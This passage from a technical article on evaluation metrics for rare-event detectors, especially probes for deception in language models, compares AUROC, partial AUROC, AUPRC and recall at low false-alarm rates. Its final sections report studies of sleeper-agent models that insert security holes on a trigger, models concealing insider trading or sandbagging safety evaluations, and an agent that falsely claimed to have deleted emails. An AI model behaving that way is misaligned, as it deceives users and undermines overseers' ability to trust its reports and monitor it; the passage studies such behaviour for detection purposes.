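| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

The probe in the worked example, with 90% recall at 1% FPR, would have an AUROC of about 0.995. Small differences in AUROC matter near the top of the scale, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 more than doubles recall at 0.01% FPR.

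In real data, the scores of positives and negatives can have different spreads. If the positives' spread is s times the negatives', AUROC is Φ(d / √(1 + s²)) and recall is Φ((d − z_f) / s). The next table compares two probes, each with an AUROC of 0.98. The positives' scores are twice as spread out as the negatives' for probe A (s = 2) and half as spread out for probe B (s = 0.5).

| FPR | Recall of probe A | Recall of probe B |
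|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 87% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 67% | 0.2% |

Probe A's ROC curve rises steeply at the left edge and then climbs slowly. Probe B's curve is much lower at first but overtakes probe A's at an FPR of about 6%. Probe B is slightly better over the rest of the axis, which is enough to make the areas equal. With 100 false alarms each on the worked example's conversations, probe A would catch 77 of the 100 deceptive ones and probe B would catch 6.

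*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* simulates a similar contrast between classifiers with good and poor "early retrieval". Some curves start even worse than probe B's. According to *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019), measured curves of real classifiers quite often dip below the diagonal near one end. When the dip is at the left end, the probe's most confident alarms are worse than random ones.

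ROC curves also often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, and that one of these is unlikely to be better at every threshold. He cites an experiment in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

McDermott and colleagues describe the same property in terms of individual mistakes. If a negative ranks just above a positive, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. In the worked example, moving a deceptive conversation from second place to first raises AUROC by 1/9,990,000, and so does moving it from 90,001st to 90,000th, although only the first swap could matter to a team that reads the top 1,000.

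They recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and also when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in early cancer screening. They argue that screening uses a low threshold because misses are so serious, so ranking mistakes among the high scores don't affect which patients the test misses. This argument applies less well to a probe for dangerous behaviour. Misses are serious there too, but a team that can review only 1% of conversations has to set a high threshold anyway.

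### Measuring only the left edge

The simplest remedy is to report recall at one low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. Partial AUROC instead measures the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing that area by the chosen FPR gives the average recall over that range. Between 0 and 1% FPR, average recall is about 83% for probe A and 27% for probe B.

Partial AUROC has more than one definition, so a reported value should come with the definition used. The scikit-learn library rescales the area so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. Probe B's partial AUROC is about 0.63 on that scale, but 27% when expressed as average recall.

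A logarithmic FPR axis shows the left edge of the ROC curve without reducing it to one number. FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary axis, but three fifths of a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, because each tenfold step has the same width. The area under the curve on such a graph is no longer AUROC, but the difference between probes A and B is obvious.

Machine-learning security researchers adopted these methods largely because of *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for instance, that someone was in a medical dataset. Many earlier papers scored these attacks by AUROC or by accuracy on a balanced set. Carlini and colleagues argued that privacy isn't a matter of averages, and they compared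 two hypothetical attacks to show why. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first threatens anybody. The first attack's AUROC would be about 0.5005 by the pairwise definition.

They then tested a real attack, which labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier, its balanced accuracy was 60%. But of the 1% of examples it was most confident about, only 48% had been in the training data. The attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and its recall at 0.1% FPR was zero. Carlini and colleagues designed a new attack that had ten times the recall of earlier ones at low FPRs. They recommended reporting recall at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full ROC curve on logarithmic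 axes. They preferred this to precision and recall because the prevalence of training examples is often unknown.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that other areas of computer security already focused on low FPRs. Their recommendation is now common practice in membership inference research. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls the logarithmic ROC curve the best way to analyse an attack. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses recall at low FPR and partial AUROC as its main metrics, arguing that partial AUROC is more stable than a single point. It reports the full AUROC only as a supplement.

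The argument for low-FPR reporting also applies to probes, but a probe used as a safeguard needs high recall too. An attacker succeeds by confidently identifying a few people, no matter how many others the attack misses. A probe that confidently caught 0.1% of deceptive conversations might be enough to prove that a model sometimes deceives, but it would be a poor safeguard.

### Hand's charge that AUROC is incoherent

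Hand's main criticism concerns the costs of errors. He argues that comparing classifiers by AUROC amounts to changing one's mind about how bad each kind of mistake is from one classifier to the next. The argument has three steps:

1. The relative cost of a miss and a false alarm determines the best threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every conversation with more than a 1% chance of being deceptive.
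2. If nobody knows the relative cost, one can calculate the lowest achievable loss for each plausible value and take a weighted average.
3. If the weights come from the classifier's own scores, so that a threshold counts for more when more examples score near it, the average loss is 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC), where p is the prevalence.

By this formula, AUROC is equivalent to an average loss, but the weights differ between classifiers. Suppose two probes both output accurate probabilities on a balanced test set. If one probe's outputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, its AUROC reflects only cases where a miss is between two thirds and one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If the other's range from 0.01 to 0.99, its AUROC also includes cases where a miss is 99 times as bad. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then judging who is taller by the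 numbers alone.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance. It is one minus the ratio of the average loss to the loss of a classifier with no skill, so it runs from 0 to 1. Users can choose their own weights, but Hand proposed a default, the Beta(2,2) distribution, so that results would be comparable. It gives most weight to cases where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

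That default, Beta(2,2), suits rare dangers badly. In the worked example, using the probe is better than never flagging anything only if a miss is more than 999 / 90, or about 11, times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(2,2) gives about 2% of its weight to cases where a miss is that much worse. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos replaced it with a default that depends on prevalence and is meant for heavily unbalanced data. In the worked example, the new weights peak where one miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, the same ratio built into TSS, but they still give only about 16% of their weight to cases where a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

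### The reply, and the case of a fixed alarm

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. (Nobody disputed that AUROC is a coherent measure of ranking.) They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen example and treated all relative costs as equally likely. If the two classes also get equal weight, the expected loss is

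(1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

Choosing the threshold at random applies the same rule to every classifier, so the objection about changing costs no longer applies. A perfect ranking still has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold often misclassifies some examples. Flach and colleagues also showed that the H-measure is a variant of an existing metric, the area under the cost curve, and that the H-measure's default weights are as arbitrary as a uniform distribution.

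Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accepted that AUROC is coherent if the threshold is set at the score of a random example, but doubted that this ever happens. Setting the threshold this way makes every flag rate equally likely, so the people running a screening programme would have to think they were as likely to investigate almost everyone as almost no one.

A probe with a fixed alarm threshold fits neither set of premises. Hand assumes that the threshold moves to its best position for each possible misclassification cost, while Flach and colleagues assume that it is chosen at random. In the worked example, a random threshold would flag about half of the conversations on average, and more than 1% of them 99 times out of 100. A team that reviews 1% of conversations and uses AUROC would therefore be judging its probe almost entirely on thresholds it would never use.

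In fact, both sides recommend something other than AUROC when the threshold is known. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that one should then use measures based on counts, such as recall, specificity and precision, and that the same applies if the flag rate is known. The other three researchers reached a similar conclusion in a longer paper. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that each way of setting a threshold has a metric that matches it, assuming that all costs are equally likely. AUROC matches a threshold that moves to flag a chosen share of examples, while a fixed threshold matches accuracy or balanced accuracy. They illustrate this with two models:

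| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Expected loss, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected loss, share flagged adjusted to the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks examples better but has the higher loss at a fixed threshold of 0.5. AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Flores and colleagues make the same criticism, that AUROC measures how well a model would perform if it were perfectly calibrated, not how well its actual outputs perform. Ben-Ami and colleagues' video probe kept an AUROC of 0.748 on new data, but its old threshold flagged nearly everything.

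For rare dangers, recall and FPR at the threshold the team will use are better metrics than accuracy. Accuracy suits a fixed threshold only if all relative costs are equally likely, and a safety team usually has reason to think that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the team knows only that the FPR will be below 1%, partial AUROC covers that range. Hand and Anagnostopoulos caution that whether partial AUROC is coherent in Hand's sense depends on how the user chooses the range and sets the threshold within it.

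### Where AUROC is the right choice

AUROC shows whether a concept can be read from the activations at all. It can also be compared across datasets with different prevalence, as long as the datasets contain similar kinds of positives and negatives.

Kantamneni and colleagues used AUROC this way on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising spam or front-page headlines, to test whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that these features would match human concepts. The team trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and other probes on the autoencoder's features. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once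 without, and compared the AUROC of the two choices on test data.

In the experiments on class imbalance, the share of positives in the training data ranged from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, and the test data had the same share. Accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because always guessing the more common class gets 50% on balanced data and 95% at either extreme. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of positives. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any of these shares.

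This is good evidence that the autoencoders didn't make concepts easier to read in general, but weaker evidence about alarms for rare behaviour. The lowest share of positives, 5%, is still 50 times the prevalence in the worked example, and two methods with the same AUROC can differ greatly at 0.1% FPR, as probes A and B do. Such a difference would have been hard to measure with this data, because the average test set had 1,945 examples. With 5% positives, an FPR of 0.1% would correspond to about two false alarms.

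A high AUROC also doesn't prove that the probe has found the intended concept. In a dataset for telling ChatGPT's text from human text, a single autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

When the concept is real, AUROC and recall at low FPR conflict because probes are imperfect. The ideal score for an example is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common its activations are among positives than among negatives. Prevalence doesn't affect this ratio. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* proves that no other score has a higher AUROC. No other score has higher recall at any fixed FPR either, by a classical result that Carlini and colleagues use to design their attack. A probe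 that ranked examples by the true likelihood ratio would therefore be best on both metrics at every prevalence. Real probes only approximate it, and two probes can have the same average error even though one is much less accurate among the highest scores.

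## Is the precision-recall curve better for rare concepts?

A precision-recall curve shows what share of a probe's alarms are correct at each level of recall, which is useful to anyone who has to read the alarms. Many researchers therefore recommend the curve, or the area under it (AUPRC), whenever positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* and *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on finding rare classes such as credit card fraud, recommend both. The advice is sound for a curve drawn at the prevalence the probe will meet in deployment. It is weaker for AUPRC, which changes with the test set's prevalence and gives most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, whether or not those mistakes matter most.

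### How the curve sinks

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in a form that isolates the effect of prevalence:

precision = recall / (recall + FPR × negatives per positive)

Only the last factor changes with prevalence, from 1 on a balanced test set to 999 at 0.1% prevalence. The table gives figures for the probe in the worked example. Those at 90% recall come directly from the formula, while the others assume that the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same variance.

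| Prevalence | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 99% recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.97% | 98.9% | 90.8% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 52.4% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 97.0% | 47.6% | 9.1% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 76.4% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.64 |

The ROC curve is the same in every row, with an AUROC of 0.995. The precision-recall curve falls first at its right end, because high recall needs a low threshold and therefore a higher FPR. Better recall can't make up for the higher FPR. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) notes that a classifier with perfect recall at 1% FPR has only 50% precision when there is one positive for every 100 negatives. At 0.1% prevalence, its precision would be 9%.

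### The case for precision and recall

People most often cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) as a reason to prefer precision-recall curves. It compares two algorithms on a cancer-detection dataset with few positives. Their ROC curves were similar and looked close to perfect, but their precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that both had a lot of room to improve.

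Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a given dataset, one probe's ROC curve is never below another's exactly when its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. This is because at equal recall, both probes catch the same number of positives, so the one with fewer false alarms has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. If one probe is better at every level of recall, either graph will show it.

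AUROC and AUPRC can rank two classifiers differently only when their curves cross. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compared two curves with AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.875. The first had an AUPRC of 0.514 and the second had 0.038, because the first ranked over half of the positives near the top.

Saito and Rehmsmeier, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found such a reversal in real data. They tested five programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of only 0.772. At the threshold where MiRFinder found a quarter of the real genes, its precision was only about 25%, which is hard to guess from its AUROC.

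Richardson and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the ROC curve. They also showed that AUPRC and AUROC can disagree for reasons other than rarity. When predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target, a leading model beat a simple baseline by 0.09 in AUPRC but only 0.02 in AUROC. The AUROC gap stayed the same when they resampled the negatives to balance the classes, but grew to 0.07 when they measured only the part of the ROC curve below 10% FPR. The AUPRC gap was larger because AUPRC emphasises the highest scores, and partial AUROC can do the same without depending on prevalence.

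### Which mistakes each area counts

AUROC, as already noted, is one minus the average FPR at the positives' scores. McDermott and colleagues derived a similar formula for AUPRC. Set the threshold t at the score of each positive in turn, and let q(t) be the share of all examples that the probe then flags. With p for prevalence,

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

The only difference that depends on the probe is the division by q(t). Because q(t) is small at high thresholds, false alarms there count for more. The share of alarms that are false is (1 − p) × FPR(t) / q(t), so AUPRC is the precision averaged over thresholds set at the positives' scores.

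The seven conversations from the AUROC example show the effect. From highest score to lowest, they are deceptive, honest, deceptive, honest, deceptive, honest and honest. Precision at the three deceptive conversations is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which averages 0.756. Two honest conversations each rank just above a deceptive one, and swapping either pair would correct a mistake.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
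|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| After swapping second and third place | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| After swapping fourth and fifth place | 0.833 | 0.806 |

McDermott and colleagues proved that AUPRC always gains more from correcting a mistake nearer the top of the ranking, while AUROC gains the same amount wherever the mistake is. In a large dataset, the gains in AUPRC can differ greatly. In the worked example, moving the highest-ranked deceptive conversation from second place to first adds 0.005 to AUPRC, while moving the lowest-ranked one from 90,001st to 90,000th adds about 0.0000000001.

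They conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC, and that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A safety team that reads only the highest-scoring conversations is in a similar position, although a miss can also do serious harm there.

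The belief that AUPRC is better for rare positives has spread with little support. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. They most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

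Medical statisticians have also criticized AUPRC. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that it has no clear interpretation and mixes how well a model separates the classes with how useful its decisions are. They also object that it ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because a healthy patient who avoids surgery has benefited. They allow that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some other fields. Monitoring is arguably one of them, because honest conversations would be left alone even without a probe.

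*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* makes the opposite criticism of AUPRC, that it gives too little weight to false alarms. AUPRC measures precision at each level of recall, but a user who can tolerate only a certain share of false alarms needs to know the highest recall available within that limit. The paper proposes an area based on that recall instead.

### Groups with fewer positives

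AUPRC's emphasis on high scores can also disadvantage some groups. If positives are much rarer in one of two groups, most of the high scores will come from the other group, and so will the mistakes to which AUPRC gives the most weight. McDermott and colleagues proved a version of this for a model whose probabilities are accurate in the group with fewer positives. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the correction that most improves AUPRC almost certainly involves two examples from the other group.

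They tested the idea on simulated groups with 5% and 1% positives. At each step they corrected whichever mistake would raise the chosen metric most. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups about equally, while choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group. In a more realistic version, each step picked the best of 15 random reshufflings, and choosing by AUPRC made the ranking in the 1% group worse. But these simulations were small. The reshuffling experiment had 100 examples per group, so the 1% group would have contained about one positive.

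The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets and checked whether a higher overall AUPRC went with a larger gap between groups defined by sex or race. Results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence. The more the prevalences differed, the more AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across apparently only eight comparisons.

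The groups for a probe might be two products. If deception occurs in 1% of a company's coding tasks and 0.01% of its chats, a developer who picks the probe with the best overall AUPRC may get one that is better on coding tasks but worse on chats. Scoring each product separately would reveal this. The same applies to different kinds of deception, especially if the rarest kind is the most dangerous.

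### Moving a curve to another prevalence

AUPRC on a balanced test set can be nearly useless for predicting how a probe will perform in deployment. The table again uses probes A and B, which have the same AUROC but very different recall at low FPRs.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUPRC at 50% prevalence | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| AUPRC at 0.1% prevalence | 0.76 | 0.04 |

No formula can convert the middle row into the bottom row, because the result depends on the shape of the whole curve. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) also show two classifiers that swap ranks on AUPRC as prevalence changes, and warn that researchers could pick the prevalence at which their own method wins.

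With the scores and labels, however, anyone can redraw the curve for a different prevalence:

1. Measure recall and FPR at every threshold on the test set, whatever its share of positives.
2. Put each pair into the precision formula with the prevalence expected in deployment.
3. Plot the new precision values against recall. Their average over the positives' scores is the new AUPRC.

This is the same as giving the two classes different weights. To move from a balanced test set to 0.1% prevalence, each negative must count 999 times as much as each positive. Williams checked the method on simulated data by using a balanced test set to predict the curve for one positive per ten negatives, and the prediction closely matched the measured curve.

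Some researchers instead discard positives until the test set has the right prevalence. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it wastes data and makes the estimates less reliable. For example, reaching a prevalence of about 0.1% in a test set with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives would mean keeping only one positive.

Re-weighting assumes that deployment will contain the same kinds of positives and negatives as the test set. It can also turn a small error in the measured FPR into a large error in the estimated precision. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the positives in the test set and flags none of the 1,000 negatives. Its estimated precision is 100% at every prevalence, but a single false alarm would cut the estimate to 47% at 0.1% prevalence. Brabec and colleagues proved that if the true recall and FPR are each within 10% of their measured values, the range of possible precision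 is at most 10 percentage points wide.

When the prevalence is unknown, a developer can show results for several possible values. Brabec and colleagues plot the precision of one operating point against prevalence on a logarithmic axis. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing precision-recall curves for several prevalences on the same graph as the ROC curve, with one minus precision on the horizontal axis so that the top-left corner is best for both kinds of curve.

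### Errors in calculating the area

Software that joins the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines will usually overstate the area. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives. At one threshold a classifier has 5 true positives and 5 false alarms, and at a lower one it has 10 true positives and 30 false alarms. If false alarms accumulate evenly in between, it will have 15 false alarms when it reaches 7 true positives. Precision is then 32%, while a straight line between the two points would give 40%.

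Connecting the points with straight lines causes the largest error when the points are far apart. For a curve with one measured point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, straight lines gave an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct method gave 0.031. Average precision, the sum that many software packages report as AUPRC, is calculated without these lines.

A single conversation can also change AUPRC a lot when there are few positives. Suppose a probe ranks all the positives first, so that its average precision is 1, and then one honest conversation moves to the top of the list. Average precision falls to 0.71 if there are five positives, but only to 0.96 if there are 100. AUROC would barely change in either case if there were thousands of negatives. With few positives, a difference of 0.2 in AUPRC between two probes may therefore come from one unusual conversation or one wrong label.

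### Dividing by prevalence

Random scores get an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so many researchers divide the AUPRC by the prevalence. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) calls the result an enrichment ratio. *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart recordings, explains that an AUPRC of 0.60 for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence is 12 times better than random.

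Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues used this ratio for probes in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026). They gave 18 language models 750 tasks each, in which the model had to call a software tool with the right arguments. They trained linear probes on each model's activations at the last token of the call to detect wrong calls. They left four models out of the probe analysis because of high error rates. For most of the remaining models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 and an AUPRC more than 3.5 times the prevalence across most layers. The average AUROC was about 0.06 higher on models with 70 billion parameters than on models with about 8 billion, and the average ratio was about 2 higher. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models.

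The ratio is hard to compare across models because its maximum is one divided by the prevalence. In the probe analysis, the prevalence was the model's error rate, which ranged from 8.8% to 16.4%, so a perfect probe would score 11.4 on one model and 6.1 on another. The larger models made fewer errors, which gave them an average maximum of about 9.2, compared with 6.9 for the smaller ones. This may explain some of their advantage in the ratio, but the advantage is probably real because they also did better on other metrics. At 90% recall, their average FPR in the later layers was about 34%, compared with 50% to 60% for the smaller models. Even 34% is far too high for a rare concept, because at 0.1% prevalence only about one alarm in 380 would be correct.

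Richardson and colleagues tested this kind of correction on three simulated classifiers at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. They divided AUPRC by the prevalence, subtracted the prevalence, or rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. None of these removed the effect of prevalence. For the probe in the worked example, AUPRC divided by prevalence is about 2 at 50% prevalence and 640 at 0.1%, although the ROC curve is the same at both. Re-weighting every dataset to one agreed prevalence before calculating AUPRC would make the comparison fairer.

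### Precision-recall-gain curves

Peter Flach, one of Hand's critics, and Meelis Kull proposed a more thorough repair in 2015. They rescaled both axes so that a value equal to the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − p) / [(1 − p) × precision]

recall gain = (recall − p) / [(1 − p) × recall]

Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − FPR / recall, so it no longer depends on prevalence. Recall gain still does.

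When positives are rare, precision gain and recall gain both bunch the useful values near 1. The probe in the worked example has a precision gain of 0.989. Cutting its FPR to 0.1% would raise precision from 8.3% to 47%, but precision gain only to 0.999. The problem is worse for recall gain because, at 0.1% prevalence, a recall of 1% already has a gain of 0.90, so nine tenths of the axis covers recall below 1%. In the worked example, that is less than one deceptive conversation out of 100, so detecting the other 99 would have little effect on the area.

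Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found a related flaw in their work on *meval*, a software toolbox for testing medical models. The area starts where recall equals the prevalence, but a small test set may have no usable point there. If the highest-scoring conversation in the worked example is deceptive, the curve starts at 1% recall, well above the 0.1% prevalence, so the full area is undefined. *meval* lets users start the area at a higher recall gain instead.

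### Precision within a review budget

If a team can read a fixed number of conversations, k, it is simpler to rank all the conversations by score, take the top k and count how many are deceptive. Dividing that count by k gives precision at k, and dividing it by the total number of deceptive conversations gives recall at k. The table shows the results for probes A and B on the 100,000 conversations of the worked example.

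| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations in the top 100 | 72 | 5 |
| Deceptive conversations in the top 1,000 | 87 | 46 |

Probe A's AUPRC is about 19 times as high as probe B's, but a team that reads 1,000 conversations would find less than twice as many deceptive ones with probe A as with probe B. AUPRC therefore exaggerates the difference between the probes for that team, although it reflects the difference fairly for a team that reads only 100 conversations.

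If two probes use the same budget, meaning they raise the same number of alarms on the same test set, then precision, recall, kappa, F1 and MCC all rank them the same way, because the probe with more hits also has fewer misses and fewer false alarms. If the budget equals the number of positives, precision and recall are also equal. *VAE-Inf* sets its thresholds this way, flagging the top 0.17% of card transactions because 0.17% are fraudulent.

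The metric should match the number of candidates the researcher can actually test. Richardson and colleagues describe a researcher who can test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, and suggest judging models by the area under the ROC curve up to 10% FPR. But if nearly all of the candidates are negative, an FPR of 10% means about 10,000 false alarms, a hundred times the number of antibodies the researcher can test. An FPR limit of 0.1% would fit better, and precision at 100 would directly measure what the researcher needs.

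Precision at k also has a ceiling. If 100 conversations are deceptive and reviewers read 1,000, even a perfect probe has a precision of 10%, so recall at k is easier to interpret.

A test set rarely has the same size or prevalence as the real traffic, so the budget has to become a share of that traffic. For 1,000 reviews per 100,000 conversations at 0.1% prevalence, the right threshold is the one where

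0.001 × recall + 0.999 × FPR = 0.01

Developers can calculate the precision-recall curve for a rare concept from the recall and FPR they measured at each threshold. The test set can be balanced, as long as it has enough negatives to measure an FPR just below 1%.

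## What do safety probes catch when false alarms are capped?

Researchers have measured recall at 1% FPR for many probes that look for deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Recall ranges from under 20% to over 95%. AUROC explains little of this variation, since most of these probes have an AUROC above 0.9. The negatives used to set the threshold and the kinds of positives in the test matter much more.

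### The early headline numbers

The best-known early result is the AUROC of 99.3% that Anthropic's two-text defection probe reached in 2024. The defection probes looked for sleeper agents that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. These probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. Anthropic also built probes from other short questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and from 50 questions that Claude wrote. Those scored above 99% too, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour. As hoped, it separated nothing on a Claude 2 base model without the planted behaviour.

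The researchers measured FPR separately on coding and general questions and reported the worse result, which guards against easy negatives. But they summarised the probes by AUROC. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 99.3% would correspond to a recall of about 87% at 1% FPR, but the actual recall could be higher or lower.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports recall at a low false positive rate (FPR) for probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It uses two training sets. One pairs simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other consists of responses to short role-playing scenarios. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that each statement in the first set appears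 twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The last five tokens are left out, so the training text stops at "The blue whale is the", before the statement turns out to be true or false. The probe can then learn only from the instruction's effect on the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on more realistic deception, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold with a 1% FPR, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

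The 1% comes from ordinary chat unrelated to deception. This chat reasonably represents most of a chatbot's traffic, but it consists largely of easy negatives, so it can't show how often the probe would flag an honest account of a suspicious share trade. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and that follow-up work found probes of this type flagging fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring, but judged that they did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

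Cooney and colleagues later replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold. After they corrected it, recall at 1% FPR fell to 73.2%, which means about 27 misses on the worked example's 100 deceptive conversations instead of one to five. A threshold calibration error like this doesn't change AUROC.

### Agents that misreport their work

Probes face a harder test with agents that carry out long tasks and then tell the user what they did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressure such as a conflicting order, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. They counted a report as deceptive if it materially misled the user about what the agent had seen or done, whatever the agent's intent. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries and deleted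 no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model judged each run, and the share it found deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers replayed finished runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probes therefore use GLM-4.7-Flash's representation of the agent's report, without access to the agent's own activations. They trained one probe each for falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation. Each run, or trajectory, gets the highest score of any token in the agent's text.

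They tested the probes on 332 real trajectories from Gemini models. Of these, 37 contained falsification and 39 contained deception of any type.

| False-alarm cap, per neutral turn | Falsification probe | All three probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |

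With the same AUROC of 0.979, the falsification probe misses four fifths of the cases at one cap and none at another.

Recall is measured per trajectory but the FPR is measured per neutral turn, so the rows aren't ordinary operating points. The agents averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a probe with a 1% FPR per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn trajectories, and one with a 5% FPR would flag 56%.

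The AUROC suggests that the true figures are lower, at least for the stricter caps. If it compares whole trajectories, as the counts beside it imply, the FPR averages 2.1% over thresholds set at the 37 positives' scores. At the 2% cap, 16 positives score below the threshold, and lowering the threshold to any of their scores would give an FPR at least as high. The share of honest trajectories flagged at this cap is therefore at most 0.021 × 37 / 16, or about 5%. The same argument gives a limit of about 3% at the 1% cap. It gives no limit at the 5% cap, where the probe misses no positives, so the perfect recall there may come with many flagged honest trajectories.

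The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes crosses its threshold. At the 5% cap it misses ten positives, although it has only two more to find than the falsification probe. At least eight of the ten are falsifications that that probe caught on its own. Each added probe produces its own false alarms, so all three presumably needed higher thresholds to stay under one cap. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were also scarce, so the researchers had to add dialogues written by a language model to the training data.

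### Sabotage probes with more training data

*Telling FIBS* reports much more favourable results. It trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of data, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. It then tested the probes on agents with a harmless main task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for.

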